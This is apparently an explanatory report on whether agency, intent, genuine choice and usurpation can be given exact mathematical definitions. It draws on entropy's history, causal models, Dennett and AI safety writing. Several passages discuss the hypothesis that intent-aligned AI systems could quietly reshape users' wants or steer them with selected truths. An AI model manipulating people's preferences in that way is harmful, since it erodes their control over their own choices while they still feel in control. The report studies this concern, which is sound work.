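# Can agency be given a mathematics? Formal definitions of intent, genuine choice and the taking over of a person's choices

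## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Agency is the capacity to act on one's own goals and so affect what happens. Law, ethics, economics and psychology rely on the idea, mostly through three everyday judgements: that someone meant to do something, that a choice was truly their own, and that someone else took the choice away from them. In clear cases, people make these judgements quickly and agree on them. But none of the three has a definition that is both exact enough to calculate with and acceptable to most specialists, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether one is possible.

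Some of the recent pressure for a definition has come from AI safety research. A common aim is to build systems that act as their users intend and, in particular, do nothing the users would judge harmful. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew objected that this standard takes the users' intent as given. Biology and society shape a person's goals, and the system that serves her can shape them too. It could then satisfy her completely while leaving her with less say over her life than before, without lying or seeking power. Asking her would not reliably reveal the loss, because people can still feel in control after they have lost it.

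In 2023 they claimed that systems aligned to intent would necessarily deplete human agency, based on an argument about optimisation and a small simulation. In *Position* (2024), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, they made the more careful claim that serving intent is insufficient even for a truthful system, and that preserving people's long-term agency "may be a more robust standard". This later claim needs little more than the premise that intent can shift under influence, and there is good evidence for that premise. Kanwal and Tran collect decades of it in *Constructive Alignment* (2026). People favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and oppose it when they hear the matching death rate. They express different preferences when asked to choose, to rate or to name a price. Finding out what a person wants can therefore change what she wants.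 Her wants can also conflict with each other, since they include passing urges, practical goals, a sense of who she is and general values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly objects to "human intentions" as a target, because the phrase is too broad to specify one and behaviour is incomplete evidence of the intentions behind it.

Mitelut and his co-authors concluded that "protecting, increasing and even describing agency is a complex and unsolved problem", and they called for a field of "agency foundations". They first propose a thought experiment about how a nearly omnipotent helper should behave if it is truthful, understands human values perfectly and has no ulterior goals. These assumptions rule out error, deceit and selfishness, leaving only the conceptual question of what such a helper could still damage. They also propose studying how AI systems represent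 the agency of others, testing how well a model could predict people's choices from neural and biometric data, and formalising rights that law already recognises, such as freedom from enslavement. *Agency Foundations* (2023), a topic page on the discussion site LessWrong, describes the proposed field and lists only one post, by Mitelut himself, though most of the relevant work goes on under other headings.

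One reader of the 2023 summary doubted that agency needs separate treatment, arguing that wanting to choose for oneself is a typical human value, so a system that learns human values will learn this one too. Mitelut replied that agency needs priority over other objectives, probably outside the ordinary process of optimisation, because human values are flexible and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shrink. The reply is partly convincing, because a system that learns the value of choosing from people whose wants it has already changed may learn a weaker version of it. Still, the objection leaves open the possibility that agency is important but nobody needs to write down a definition of it.

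### Intent, genuine choice and usurpation

"Agency" is too broad to define in a single step. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) says scholars generally understand it as "the capacity to act intentionally", which means intention must be defined too. The paper then broadens "intention" to cover any impetus for action, so that the word can apply to machines. This broader sense no longer distinguishes what someone aims at from what she merely expects to follow, a distinction on which criminal courts spend a good deal of time.

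This report relies mainly on three narrower notions. *Intent* is what an agent acts to bring about, as opposed to what it merely foresees. For example, a dentist foresees pain but intends a sound tooth. A *genuine choice* is one made among real alternatives and for motives that are the person's own. *Usurpation* is one party taking over another's choice, so that the usurper settles the outcome. *Counsel*, a related but benign notion, is influence on a person's beliefs or wants that leaves the choice hers. If such influence does not leave the choice hers, it is *manipulation*.

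Intent, genuine choice and the taking over of a person's choices are distinct notions, so a definition of one will not define the others. A woman who signs a contract because of forged accounts fully intends to sign, yet one might hesitate to call the choice her own. If a flood closes every employer in town but one, a worker there has no real alternatives, though nobody has taken over her choices. It is also unclear whether taking over someone's choices requires intent. A music service that narrows a listener's taste as a by-product of keeping him listening may take over his choices without anyone intending it.

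### Five advisers

This report uses five invented cases to test definitions. All five begin and end the same way. A person has job offers from three firms, A, B and C. Left alone, she would take A. An adviser intervenes, and she takes B.

1. The adviser tells her relevant truths. Firm A is in financial trouble and has only an even chance of lasting the year.
2. The adviser tells her the same thing about A, and it is a lie.
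3. The adviser tells her only truths, selected to steer her. She hears about the lawsuit against A and the finance director who left, and nothing about the new investor who has made the firm safe.
4. The adviser makes offers A and C lapse before she sees them.
5. Over several months the adviser changes what she wants from work, until regular hours matter more to her than the ambitious projects that would have drawn her to A.

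The *no-intervention baseline* is what a person would have wanted or done if the influencing party had done nothing. Here the baseline is the same in all five cases, and so is the final choice, so a test that looks only at whether the adviser changed what she chose can't tell the cases apart.

Most people would say the adviser did nothing wrong in case 1 and acted wrongly in cases 2 and 4. They would be unsure about case 3, where he tells the client only selected truths. Every adviser leaves out most of what he knows, and selecting facts is part of an advocate's job, but this client ends up with a false picture of firm A even though nobody told her anything false. They would also be unsure about case 5, because parents and teachers change what people want too. Kanwal and Tran cite moral education and public health work on smoking as examples of institutions shaping preferences openly and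 on purpose. Many people would want to know more before judging the adviser, such as whether he told her what he was doing or earned a commission from B.

The verdicts on honest advice and on the liar are firm, so a definition is wrong if it implies that honest advice is objectionable or that the liar's conduct is not. Cases 3 and 5 have no settled verdict to match, and people might learn something about their own concept from how a good definition classifies them.

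### Utilities, causes and policies

Most of the proposed definitions draw on a small stock of mathematical tools, and the adviser's client can illustrate them.

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, representing how strongly an agent prefers it. Suppose she puts 10 on a job at A that lasts, 6 on a job at B, 3 on a job at C, and 0 on joining A and seeing it fail. Only comparisons carry meaning here: doubling every number, or adding five to each, would change none of her choices. The *expected utility* of an option *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility:

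EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

At the start she thinks A has an 80 per cent chance of lasting, so A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to her. B, which she regards as safe, is worth 6, so she prefers A. After the adviser lowers her estimate to 50 per cent, A is worth 5 and she prefers B. In case 5 the adviser leaves the probability at 80 per cent but lowers the value she places on A, if it lasts, from 10 to 7. A is then worth 5.6, and she again prefers B.

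An adviser can therefore change her probabilities (cases 1, 2 and 3), her options (case 4) or her utilities (case 5). If the honest adviser, the liar and the selective truth-teller all lead her to the same probability of 50 per cent, her calculation is the same in all three cases. The calculation doesn't show whether that figure is right or how she arrived at it.

A *causal model* can record that. It consists of a set of variables with rules for how each depends on others, from which one can compute the effects of interventions. Take four variables: the condition of firm A (sound or shaky), the adviser's report, her belief and her choice. With an honest adviser the report matches the condition. Her belief matches the report, and she chooses A if she believes the firm sound and B otherwise. As a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to the one that depends on it:

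condition → report → belief → choice

An *intervention* sets one variable directly, discarding the rule that normally determines it and keeping all the other rules. Suppose the firm is sound and an intervention sets the report to "shaky", written do(report = shaky) in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation. Her belief and choice change, but the firm stays sound. Someone who instead observes an honest adviser say "shaky" may infer that the firm is in trouble, because the rule linking the report to the firm's condition still holds.

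The complaint about intent alignment can be stated briefly in these terms. Mitelut and his co-authors draw the usual picture of a safe system with no arrow leading into the human's evaluation, so in that picture nothing the system does could alter it. Their corrected diagram adds arrows from social, biological and other influences, some of which form loops.

So far, we have applied expected utility only to a single decision. The standard tool for decisions spread over time is the *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for what happens. "Markov" means that earlier history doesn't affect what happens next once the present state and action are known. A *policy* is a rule for what an agent does in each situation.

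Suppose now that she holds only offer B, worth 6, and each month may accept it or wait. If she waits, there is a 30 per cent chance that she gets a secure offer from A, worth 10, a 10 per cent chance that she loses B and gets nothing, and a 60 per cent chance that nothing changes. The policy "accept at once" is worth 6. Let V be the value of the policy "wait until something changes, and take A if it comes". If delay itself does not reduce the value of the outcomes to her, then V = 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × V, which gives V = 7.5, so she does better to wait.

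Rewards in such a process are normally fixed, so it cannot represent case 5. One remedy is to include her wants in the state, so that actions can change them. Kanwal and Tran do this in a model where a system's actions change both the world and how the person evaluates it. A policy can then be scored by either her old wants or her new ones, and the mathematics does not determine which to use.

### Four things a mathematics of agency could be

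Someone who asks for a mathematics of agency may want a definition, a measurement, a procedure or a proof.

A *formal definition* is stated in mathematical terms and determines whether the concept applies in every case described in those terms. Given a causal model of the adviser and his client, and the client's utilities, a formal definition of usurpation would return a yes or a no. Optimists cite entropy, a vague notion that physics made exact. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that manipulation, agency and related concepts have no "True Name", John Wentworth's term for a definition that still captures the intended notion when a strong optimiser pursues it. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, don't look for a canonical definition either, but on milder grounds. They treat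 agency as a profile of seven capacities, each a matter of degree: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. They consider a sponge larva looking for a place on the reef a modest sort of agent, even though it scores low on most of these capacities.

People can measure something and compare the results while still disputing its definition. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research institute RAND, found no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making and proposed three. All three concern decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can together settle an outcome. They measure how decisive power is distributed, how small a decisive coalition can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones. One can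 count coalitions without defining what makes a member's vote her own. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a design proposal for AI companions, asks for several separate scores instead of one. One of these is whether the user keeps "meaningful control over goals, decisions, and actions", which still depends on the undefined notion because someone must judge what control is "meaningful".

A procedure would take a description of any system and compute whether it usurps a person's choices, while a proof establishes whether one given system, such as a particular adviser or program, does so.

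Failure at one of these tasks does not imply failure at the others. Doctors grade pain by asking patients for a number from 0 to 10, which requires no exact definition of pain. The number of hairs on Julius Caesar's head on the morning he died is well defined, but nobody will ever measure it. "This program eventually stops" is an exact statement, yet Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it is true. Even so, a student can often prove in a minute whether a particular three-line program stops.

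The one real dependence among the four is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove. But that statement can be much narrower than "this system respects her agency". An engineer might prove that an advice program never withdraws an offer before the client has seen it. That would rule out case 4 for that program, however usurpation is defined.

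## How entropy became precise, and whether agency could follow

Optimists cite entropy as the precedent for a mathematics of agency. Early in the nineteenth century, engineers knew that heat flows from hot things to cold ones and that steam engines waste most of their fuel, but nobody had a quantity that separated possible changes from impossible ones. Fifty years later, physicists had one. Their success depended on several conditions, and agency may not meet them all.

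### Heat, temperature and closed cycles

In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, published a short book on how much work an engine can get out of heat. Scientists largely ignored it. Carnot argued that the limit depends only on the two temperatures between which the engine works, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else. He imagined an engine that runs equally well backwards, using work to move heat from a cold body to a hot one. If another engine got more work from the same heat, it could drive the reversible engine backwards, which would return the heat to the hot body and leave some work over. Repeating this would produce endless work from nothing, which is impossible, so no engine can do better than the reversible one.

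Nobody could build such an engine. Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls the idea of a reversible process "internally contradictory", because everything in it must stay in perfect balance while the process moves forward. Carnot also believed, wrongly, that heat is a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. Physicists later abandoned the fluid theory but kept his limit on efficiency and the idealized engine.

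The German physicist Rudolf Clausius repaired the theory in the 1850s by allowing the engine to turn some of the heat into work. Take a reversible engine between a body at 400 K and one at 300 K (temperatures in kelvins, counted from absolute zero). Out of 1,200 joules from the hot body it turns a quarter, 300 joules, into work, and it passes 900 joules to the cold body. Now divide each quantity of heat by the temperature at which it passes. The engine takes in 1,200/400 = 3 joules per kelvin and gives out 900/300 = 3. Clausius found that the two sides cancel in the same way for every reversible cycle, however complicated:

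∮ δQ/T = 0

Here δQ is a small amount of heat entering at temperature T, and the circle means the sum runs around a closed loop. If the sum is zero for every loop, any two reversible routes from a state X to a state Y give the same total, because going out by one and back by the other makes a loop. The total therefore depends only on X and Y. Clausius had found a property of the states, and in 1865 he named it entropy, from a Greek word for transformation.

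The heat a gas absorbs in going from one state to another depends on the route. Suppose a mole of helium starts at 300 K, doubles its volume and ends at 300 K. If it expands slowly at constant temperature, it absorbs about 1,729 joules. If it warms at constant pressure until its volume doubles, then cools at constant volume, it absorbs about 2,494 joules net. Yet heat divided by temperature, summed along the route, is 5.76 joules per kelvin in both cases.

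Suppose the 1,200 joules pass straight from the 400 K body to the 300 K body with no engine between them, and that both bodies are large enough to keep their temperatures. The hot body loses 3 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 1,200/300 = 4, so the total rises by 1 joule per kelvin. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the reverse flow cannot happen on its own, because it would lower the total by 1 joule per kelvin. An engine could have got 300 joules of work from that heat, and this lost work equals the entropy increase multiplied by the colder temperature, 1 × 300.

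### Counting arrangements, measuring uncertainty

In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann reached the same quantity from the other end, by counting. A gas with a given volume and temperature could have its molecules in any of an enormous number of arrangements, or microstates. If W is that number, the entropy is

S = k ln W

where k is a constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. When the helium doubles its volume, each molecule has twice as many places to be, so W doubles once for every one of the 6.02 × 10²³ molecules. The formula then gives a rise of 5.76 joules per kelvin, the number that Clausius's method gives from heat and thermometers alone.

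Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, was thinking about telephone and telegraph messages when he published his own measure in 1948. For a quantity *X* that takes each value *x* with probability p(*x*), it is

H(*X*) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, his is the only formula that meets a few modest requirements, such as giving the same total whether a choice happens in one stage or two. Doubling the helium's volume adds one bit of uncertainty per molecule, about which half it is in. One bit corresponds to k ln 2 in Boltzmann's units, so the total is again 5.76 joules per kelvin.

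From the same formula comes *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity carries about another:

I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*,*Y*)

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Suppose firm A is equally likely to be sound or shaky. An honest adviser's report carries one bit of information about the firm. The report of an adviser who always states the opposite of the truth also carries one bit, because anyone who knows his habit can reverse it. The report of an adviser who always says "shaky" carries none. Shannon deliberately left out truth and meaning because a telephone engineer doesn't need them, so mutual information alone cannot distinguish an honest adviser from a perfectly consistent liar.

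### Entropy from an ordering

Clausius's definition of entropy was circular. It uses heat and temperature, and according to the publisher's description of the textbook *The Entropy Principle*, neither has an accurate definition without entropy. Lieb and Yngvason (1997) removed the circularity in *The Physics and Mathematics of the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, which they revised for publication in 1999, by starting from the more basic question of which states can turn into which.

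*A Fresh Look at Entropy and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2000) explains the idea to other physicists with a thought experiment. A system in state X is shut in a room with a gorilla, any machinery and a weight. The gorilla may do anything, including tearing the system apart. If the system can end up in state Y with the gorilla and the machinery as they were, and at most the weight moved up or down, then Y is *adiabatically accessible* from X, written X ≺ Y. The second law amounts to a list of the pairs for which X ≺ Y holds.

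Lieb and Yngvason asked what the list must be like for a single number to encode it. Most of their requirements are hard to quarrel with. Every state can reach itself. If X can reach Y and Y can reach Z, then X can reach Z. Changes that are possible separately are possible side by side, and doubling the amount of everything alters nothing. One can cut a system in two and join it up again, and vanishingly small disturbances make no difference to what is possible. The last requirement, *comparability*, is less obvious: of any two states with the same chemical make-up, at least one can reach the other. Given all this, there is a function S such that, for comparable states,

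X ≺ Y if and only if S(X) ≤ S(Y)

The entropy of two systems taken together is the sum of their separate entropies, and with that condition the entropy function S is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Its value can be found without a thermometer. On a scale where a kilogram of ice has entropy 0 and a kilogram of steam has entropy 1, the entropy of a kilogram of water is the largest fraction of a kilogram of steam that can be turned into water, together with the remaining fraction as ice, by a process whose only other lasting effect is to raise or lower a weight.

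The proof depends on comparability. Lieb and Yngvason describe a toy world of solid blocks in which people can only rub a block, which adds energy, or bring two blocks into contact, which evens out their temperatures. Suppose two identical blocks have energies 4 and 6 in one state, and 3 and 9 in another. Nobody can get from the first state to the second, because the cooler block has nothing colder to lose energy to. Nobody can go back either, because the total energy would have to fall from 12 to 10. Comparability therefore fails, and no additive entropy function describes that world. In the real world, refrigerators and engines can connect such states, and the 1997 paper derives comparability for simple systems from assumptions about pressure and thermal equilibrium. For mixtures and chemical reactions, experiments still have to determine whether it holds.

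The result has limits that people who cite entropy as a model tend to leave out. It covers only equilibrium states. *The physics and mathematics of the second law of thermodynamics* makes "no attempt" to define entropy for other states, and how to do so is still disputed. The philosopher Giovanni Valente and his co-authors also found an ambiguity in the axioms, similar to one in Constantin Carathéodory's 1909 version of the second law, which implies that some nearby states can't be reached but leaves open whether entropy rises or falls. So even the best example of a vague notion made exact applies only to a restricted range of states, and its direction of time may have to come from elsewhere. A definition of agency could likewise be worthwhile even if it covered only some kinds of choice.

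### What the success needed

This work depended on thermometers, which were hard to check. As the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), testing whether mercury expands evenly as it warms requires already knowing the temperature, and the only way to know it was with a thermometer. Even water, whose boiling point was supposed to be fixed, boiled at different temperatures in different vessels. In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault got round the problem by requiring only that thermometers of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass failed this test, while air thermometers did well. Physicists thus had repeatable measurements before they had a theory of temperature, and they then used the theory to improve the measurements.

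Agency has no instrument comparable to the air thermometer. Asking people whether they feel in control is unreliable, since the feeling can outlast the control. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* suggests a test based on prediction, in which a machine has pre-empted a person's agency once it forecasts her choices beyond some accuracy, "e.g. >30%". But random guessing among three job offers is right 33 per cent of the time, so the threshold would have to vary with the number of options. A more serious problem is that an old friend who knows how much she hates commuting could also predict her choice without taking any control from her, so the test measures predictability rather than loss of agency. It can still be held to Regnault's modest standard: two predictors trained on different records of the same person should at least agree about how predictable she is, and researchers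 could check whether they do.

Path independence is a harder condition to meet. Economists hope that every rational agent has a utility function, so that what it wants depends only on its current state. Some theorems derive this from the assumption that nobody can drain the agent of money through a series of trades. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives an example where the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares each of Apple and Google, and later 150 of each. Along one path they might end up willing to trade two Apple shares for one of Google, and along another path one for one, because different traders got rich on the way. Nobody can make a sure profit from an ideal market like this, yet it has no utility function.

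Usurpation seems path-dependent in a stronger sense. Suppose two clients have the same beliefs, wants and offers, but one came to care about regular hours over some years of working life and the other because of the fifth adviser's months of effort. Anyone who thinks that only the second has lost something is judging how she came to care, because no function of present state could distinguish the two clients. Usurpation would then not be a quantity like entropy, which depends only on the present state. It could still be defined exactly, since heat also depends on the path and physicists measure it to several decimal places. Like heat, usurpation could be defined as a sum over what happened along the way.

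Wentworth puts most weight on laws. One can measure force by how far a spring stretches, but the concept is trusted because force is reliably related to mass and acceleration. He expects similar relations among agency, optimisation and world models, and thinks researchers will have to define them together. He told AXRP that a theorem built on the wrong concepts has to assume a lot and yields little. By that standard, the utility theorems are the closest thing agency has to a law, and the market is a counterexample to them. Wentworth finds the counterexample useful because it exposes the theorems' unstated assumption that preferences ignore history. Clausius was in a much stronger position, because no one has yet found even a tiny exception to the second law.

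Entropy also has independent definitions that agree. Measuring heat, counting molecules and counting bits all give 5.76 joules per kelvin for the helium, and Lieb and Yngvason explain why different measurements of entropy must agree, since only one function fits the list of possible changes. Definitions of agency have not converged so far. Hallgren (2026), a survey of how AI, cybernetics, cognitive science, economics and biology model agents, treats calling something an agent as a way of compressing a description of it, which each field chooses because it predicts well for that field's purposes. If that is right, the fields' definitions aren't competing measurements of one quantity, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. But the evidence is still early. Shannon's definition of entropy came more than eighty years after Clausius's, and nobody looking at Clausius's could have predicted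 that the two would match.

### Whose variables?

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that a system has an entropy only relative to the variables used to describe it. In a 1992 essay on mixing gases, he imagined two kinds of argon that no known experiment can tell apart. A chemist who mixes a mole of each, starting from equal volumes, records no change in entropy, because as far as she can tell nothing has happened. Later, someone discovers whifnium, an imaginary substance that dissolves only one of the two kinds. With a whifnium membrane, an engineer can get up to about 3,460 joules of work from the mixing at 300 K, and he records an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin. Jaynes held that the chemist and the engineer are both right, because they describe the gas with different variables.

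This apparent subjectivity does little harm, because two people who track the same variables get the same entropy whatever they hope or believe. The choice of variables also has consequences that neither of them controls. The chemist's figure correctly gives the work available to someone without whifnium, but if she bets that nobody can get work from mixing the two gases, she will lose, because the engineer can.

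Dependence on the describer's *beliefs* would be more worrying, and Daniel C, writing on the Alignment Forum about work with Aram Ebtekar, objects to it. His example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts gas molecules with a tiny door and must record what it has done. The free space left in its memory limits how much more it can sort. On Shannon's formula, the entropy of that memory depends on the probabilities an onlooker assigns to its contents, but it would be odd if the demon could sort more or less because the onlooker changed her mind. *Algorithmic thermodynamics* instead uses the length of the shortest computer program that prints out a description of the state. A memory full of alternating zeros and ones has low entropy on this measure because a short program can reproduce it, so the demon can compress the record to free up space. One still has to decide how coarsely to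 divide up the states and which programming language to use, though Daniel C reports an argument that the language makes little difference in realistic cases. The measure is more objective than Shannon's, but it can't be computed in general because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

Like entropy, agency could depend on the choice of variables and still be defined precisely. Some researchers hold that whether something is an agent depends on the frame of reference, and the philosopher Christian List locates a person's alternatives at a coarse level of description. As in the whifnium bet, leaving out a variable can lead to a wrong prediction. An observer who tracks the client's offers and beliefs but not her wants will wrongly expect her to take A in case 5. But suppose two observers disagree about whether the adviser's commission belongs in the description, and both correctly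 predict that she will take B. The comparison with Jaynes fails here, because they can still disagree about whether the choice was her own, and no experiment will make either of them lose money.

### Replacing a concept

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Rudolf Carnap called the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one *explication*. He set four standards. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. It should have exact rules. It should be fruitful, above all in letting people state general laws. And it should be as simple as the other three standards allow. Zoologists' concept of fish excludes whales, which ordinary speakers once included, and most people accept the difference. Temperature replaced warmth in a similar way. A metal railing feels colder than a wooden door beside it, but a thermometer shows the same temperature for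 both, and we accept its reading.

P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 volume on Carnap, that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. He argued that someone puzzled by an everyday concept wants to understand how it works in ordinary talk, and that a scientific substitute doesn't help him, just as a physiology textbook doesn't help a man who says he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocket knife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a finer blade.

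Entropy is weak evidence in this dispute because Clausius coined the word. There was hardly any everyday concept for his definition to match, so it succeeded by being exact and fruitful, with almost no test of similarity. But courts, doctors and families use the idea of "her own choice" daily, and a definition that counted honest advice as an offence would be useless to them however elegant the theorems. I think Strawson is right about the person who wants to know what we mean when we call a choice someone's own. He is less persuasive about an engineer who has to decide what an advice program may do. She needs a criterion by some deadline, and if it matches the firm verdicts on honest advice and lying, she can accept a surprising verdict on selective truth, as zoologists accept that whales are not fish.

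Computer science has the best example of how hard it is to know whether an exact definition fits an informal idea. Before 1936 mathematicians had an informal idea of a calculation that a clerk could carry out by following rules, without ingenuity. In that year Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed an exact version, Turing's in terms of a simple imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The claim that these definitions capture the informal idea is the *Church–Turing thesis*. Mathematicians can prove that the two definitions pick out the same functions, but not that either matches the informal idea, because a proof needs exact statements and the informal idea isn't exact. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich derived the thesis from axioms about algorithms, but that leaves open whether the axioms fit the informal idea.

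Nearly everyone accepts the thesis anyway, because very different definitions turned out to be equivalent and no one has produced a rule-following calculation that falls outside them. Turing also argued that his machine can do any calculation a human clerk can, since the clerk sees only a few symbols at a time and her mind can be in only finitely many distinct states. His analysis convinced Kurt Gödel, who had doubted Church's proposal. A definition of agency could earn acceptance in the same way, without a proof that it fits the informal idea, since the definition of computability has no such proof either. But people do not yet agree on cases of agency as mathematicians agreed on what counted as a calculation. People who have thought hard about the adviser who steers with selected truths, for example, still disagree about whether he took over the choice.

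### Definitions under pressure

Wentworth wants a definition to pass a stricter test than fitting familiar cases. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking what it stands for once people optimise for it. He illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that made masses of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and a few huge, useless ones when they rewarded weight. He uses "true name" for a definition that still tracks what it stands for when people optimise for it.

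He argues that such definitions exist. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its secrets by radio, so they ensure that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. A clever eavesdropper can still recover the secrets from subtler statistical patterns. For example, if the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is exactly zero. Yet the leak carries about 0.92 bits, because it reveals whether the internal signal was 0. If the engineers had ensured zero mutual information instead, even a clever eavesdropper could have learned nothing about the secrets from the radio signal.

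Several readers objected that nobody can achieve exactly zero, or confirm it from a finite sample. Two fair, independent coins tossed three times each may both come up heads, heads, tails, which looks like a perfect connection. Wentworth replies that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere. If measured scores are never more than one point away from true scores, the option with the best measured score is at most two points worse than the best option. The nail factory went wrong because the planners' measure was good for ordinary nails but useless for the strange ones it encouraged. He adds that engineers needn't test a finished device from outside, because they can design it so that the leak is close to zero. That is a fair answer for radios, whose makers know how they built them, although one reader pointed out that a device may also leak through a channel nobody thought to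 model, such as vibration. The answer is weaker for people, because nobody has a blueprint of the client, and an adviser may find a way to influence her that nobody writing a definition had imagined.

The adviser cases do show why Wentworth thinks proxies are dangerous. If the adviser earns a large commission on B and is forbidden only to say anything false, he will steer her with selected truths. If he must tell her everything relevant, he may let the other offers lapse, and if those offers are protected, he can start trying to change what she wants. Each rule would have been good enough for an adviser with nothing to gain. A true name for usurpation would have to cover all of these methods and any that nobody has yet tried, which is why Byrnes's doubt that manipulation has a true name matters so much. Wentworth concedes that people sometimes solve the problem without the mathematics. Competition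 and reputation led to usable nails, and cryptographers trusted the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each random key only once, before anyone proved it secure. But he thinks people often get it wrong and find out late.

He is less convincing on whether a true name must exist. People find it natural to describe bacteria and markets as having goals, and he told AXRP that whatever is "understandable intuitively" will be understandable mathematically. That is true of some intuitions, but others come from several unrelated habits of thought that share a word, so there is no single concept to define mathematically.

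### Choosing as a physical process

So far, entropy has served as an analogy for agency, but the theoretical physicist Carlo Rovelli treats agency itself as a thermodynamic phenomenon. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), he asks how an agent can affect the future but not the past when the basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. He also asks where the information comes from when someone picks one of *N* alternatives and so produces log₂ *N* bits.

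Rovelli's answer to both is that choosing is an irreversible process. In his model a hot body, the agent, occasionally touches a colder world made of *N* parts. At each contact some heat Q passes into one of the parts, which for a while stands out from the others. Someone who sees only the large-scale facts can tell which part it is only after the contact. The total entropy of agent and world rises by Q/T(world) − Q/T(agent). With 1,200 joules of heat, a world at 300 K and an agent at 400 K, this is the earlier +1 joule per kelvin. Rovelli argues that the information requires this rise, so the number of bits cannot exceed the rise in entropy measured in the same units. At equal temperatures the entropy would not rise, so there would be no choices.

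This is neat physics, but it places almost no limit on human affairs. Choosing one job offer out of three produces 1.58 bits and requires an entropy increase of only about 1.5 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, while an increase of one joule per kelvin would be enough for some 10²³ bits. The model also leaves out nearly everything in the three everyday judgements about agency. The hot body has no aim and does not prefer any part of the world to another. Rovelli defines agency so broadly that a meteorite striking the Moon is an "external agent" if we ignore the reasons for its path, and he concludes that agency always depends on ignoring some physical links.

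He does discuss people who act on their values, but with an odd result. If a person's moral values and calculations are enough to explain what she does, he classes her as an "internal agent", like a chess computer following its rules, and holds that the choice itself produces no entropy. The irreversible process is needed only when her reasons are not enough and microscopic detail determines the choice. On this account, the client who works out that B is worth 6 and A is worth 5, and therefore takes B, would generate no new information by choosing, whether the figures came from an honest adviser or a liar.

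## Telling an agent from a mere mechanism

Rovelli's meteorite poses a problem for definitions of intent and usurpation, because both notions apply only to agents. Suppose a boulder crushes the offices of firm A on the night before the client would have accepted its offer. The client loses the option just as she does in case 4, but nobody has taken over her choice. A definition of usurpation must therefore exclude the boulder.

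A utility function alone can't distinguish an agent from a mechanism. If we assign a falling boulder a utility of 1 for the path it actually takes and 0 for every other path, it maximises its utility perfectly. The same construction works for a thermostat or a man asleep in a chair. A useful criterion has to separate goals that help explain behaviour from goals that could be assigned to anything. It should at least reject the boulder and accept a person. People disagree about thermostats, so they are a good test of which properties a criterion depends on.

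### The intentional stance

Most of the formal proposals descend from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behaviour people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. This is the best way to predict how a rock will slide down a slope, an example from *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online guide to Dennett's view. In the *design stance*, we rely on what the thing is for. Someone who sets an alarm clock for seven expects it to ring at seven, whatever is inside it. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. The philosopher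 Stephen Stich explains in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if the intentional stance is useful for predicting its behaviour.

The rock fails the test because "it wants to reach the ground" predicts only that it will go down, while physics also predicts when and where it will land. The client passes easily, because anyone who knows that she wants a secure job and thinks firm A is shaky can predict her choice without knowing anything about her neurons.

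The thermostat also passes, but barely. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett spells out that Dennett allows us to say the thermostat closed the switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would get it there. Bennett adds a stricter test, the *unity condition*, which requires that mentioning a goal unite behaviour that a description of the mechanism leaves separate. An animal looks for food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. A physiologist would probably find nothing common to all these movements that sets them apart from the animal's other behaviour, so only the goal unites them. A simple thermostat fails the condition because it has one mechanism that does one thing.

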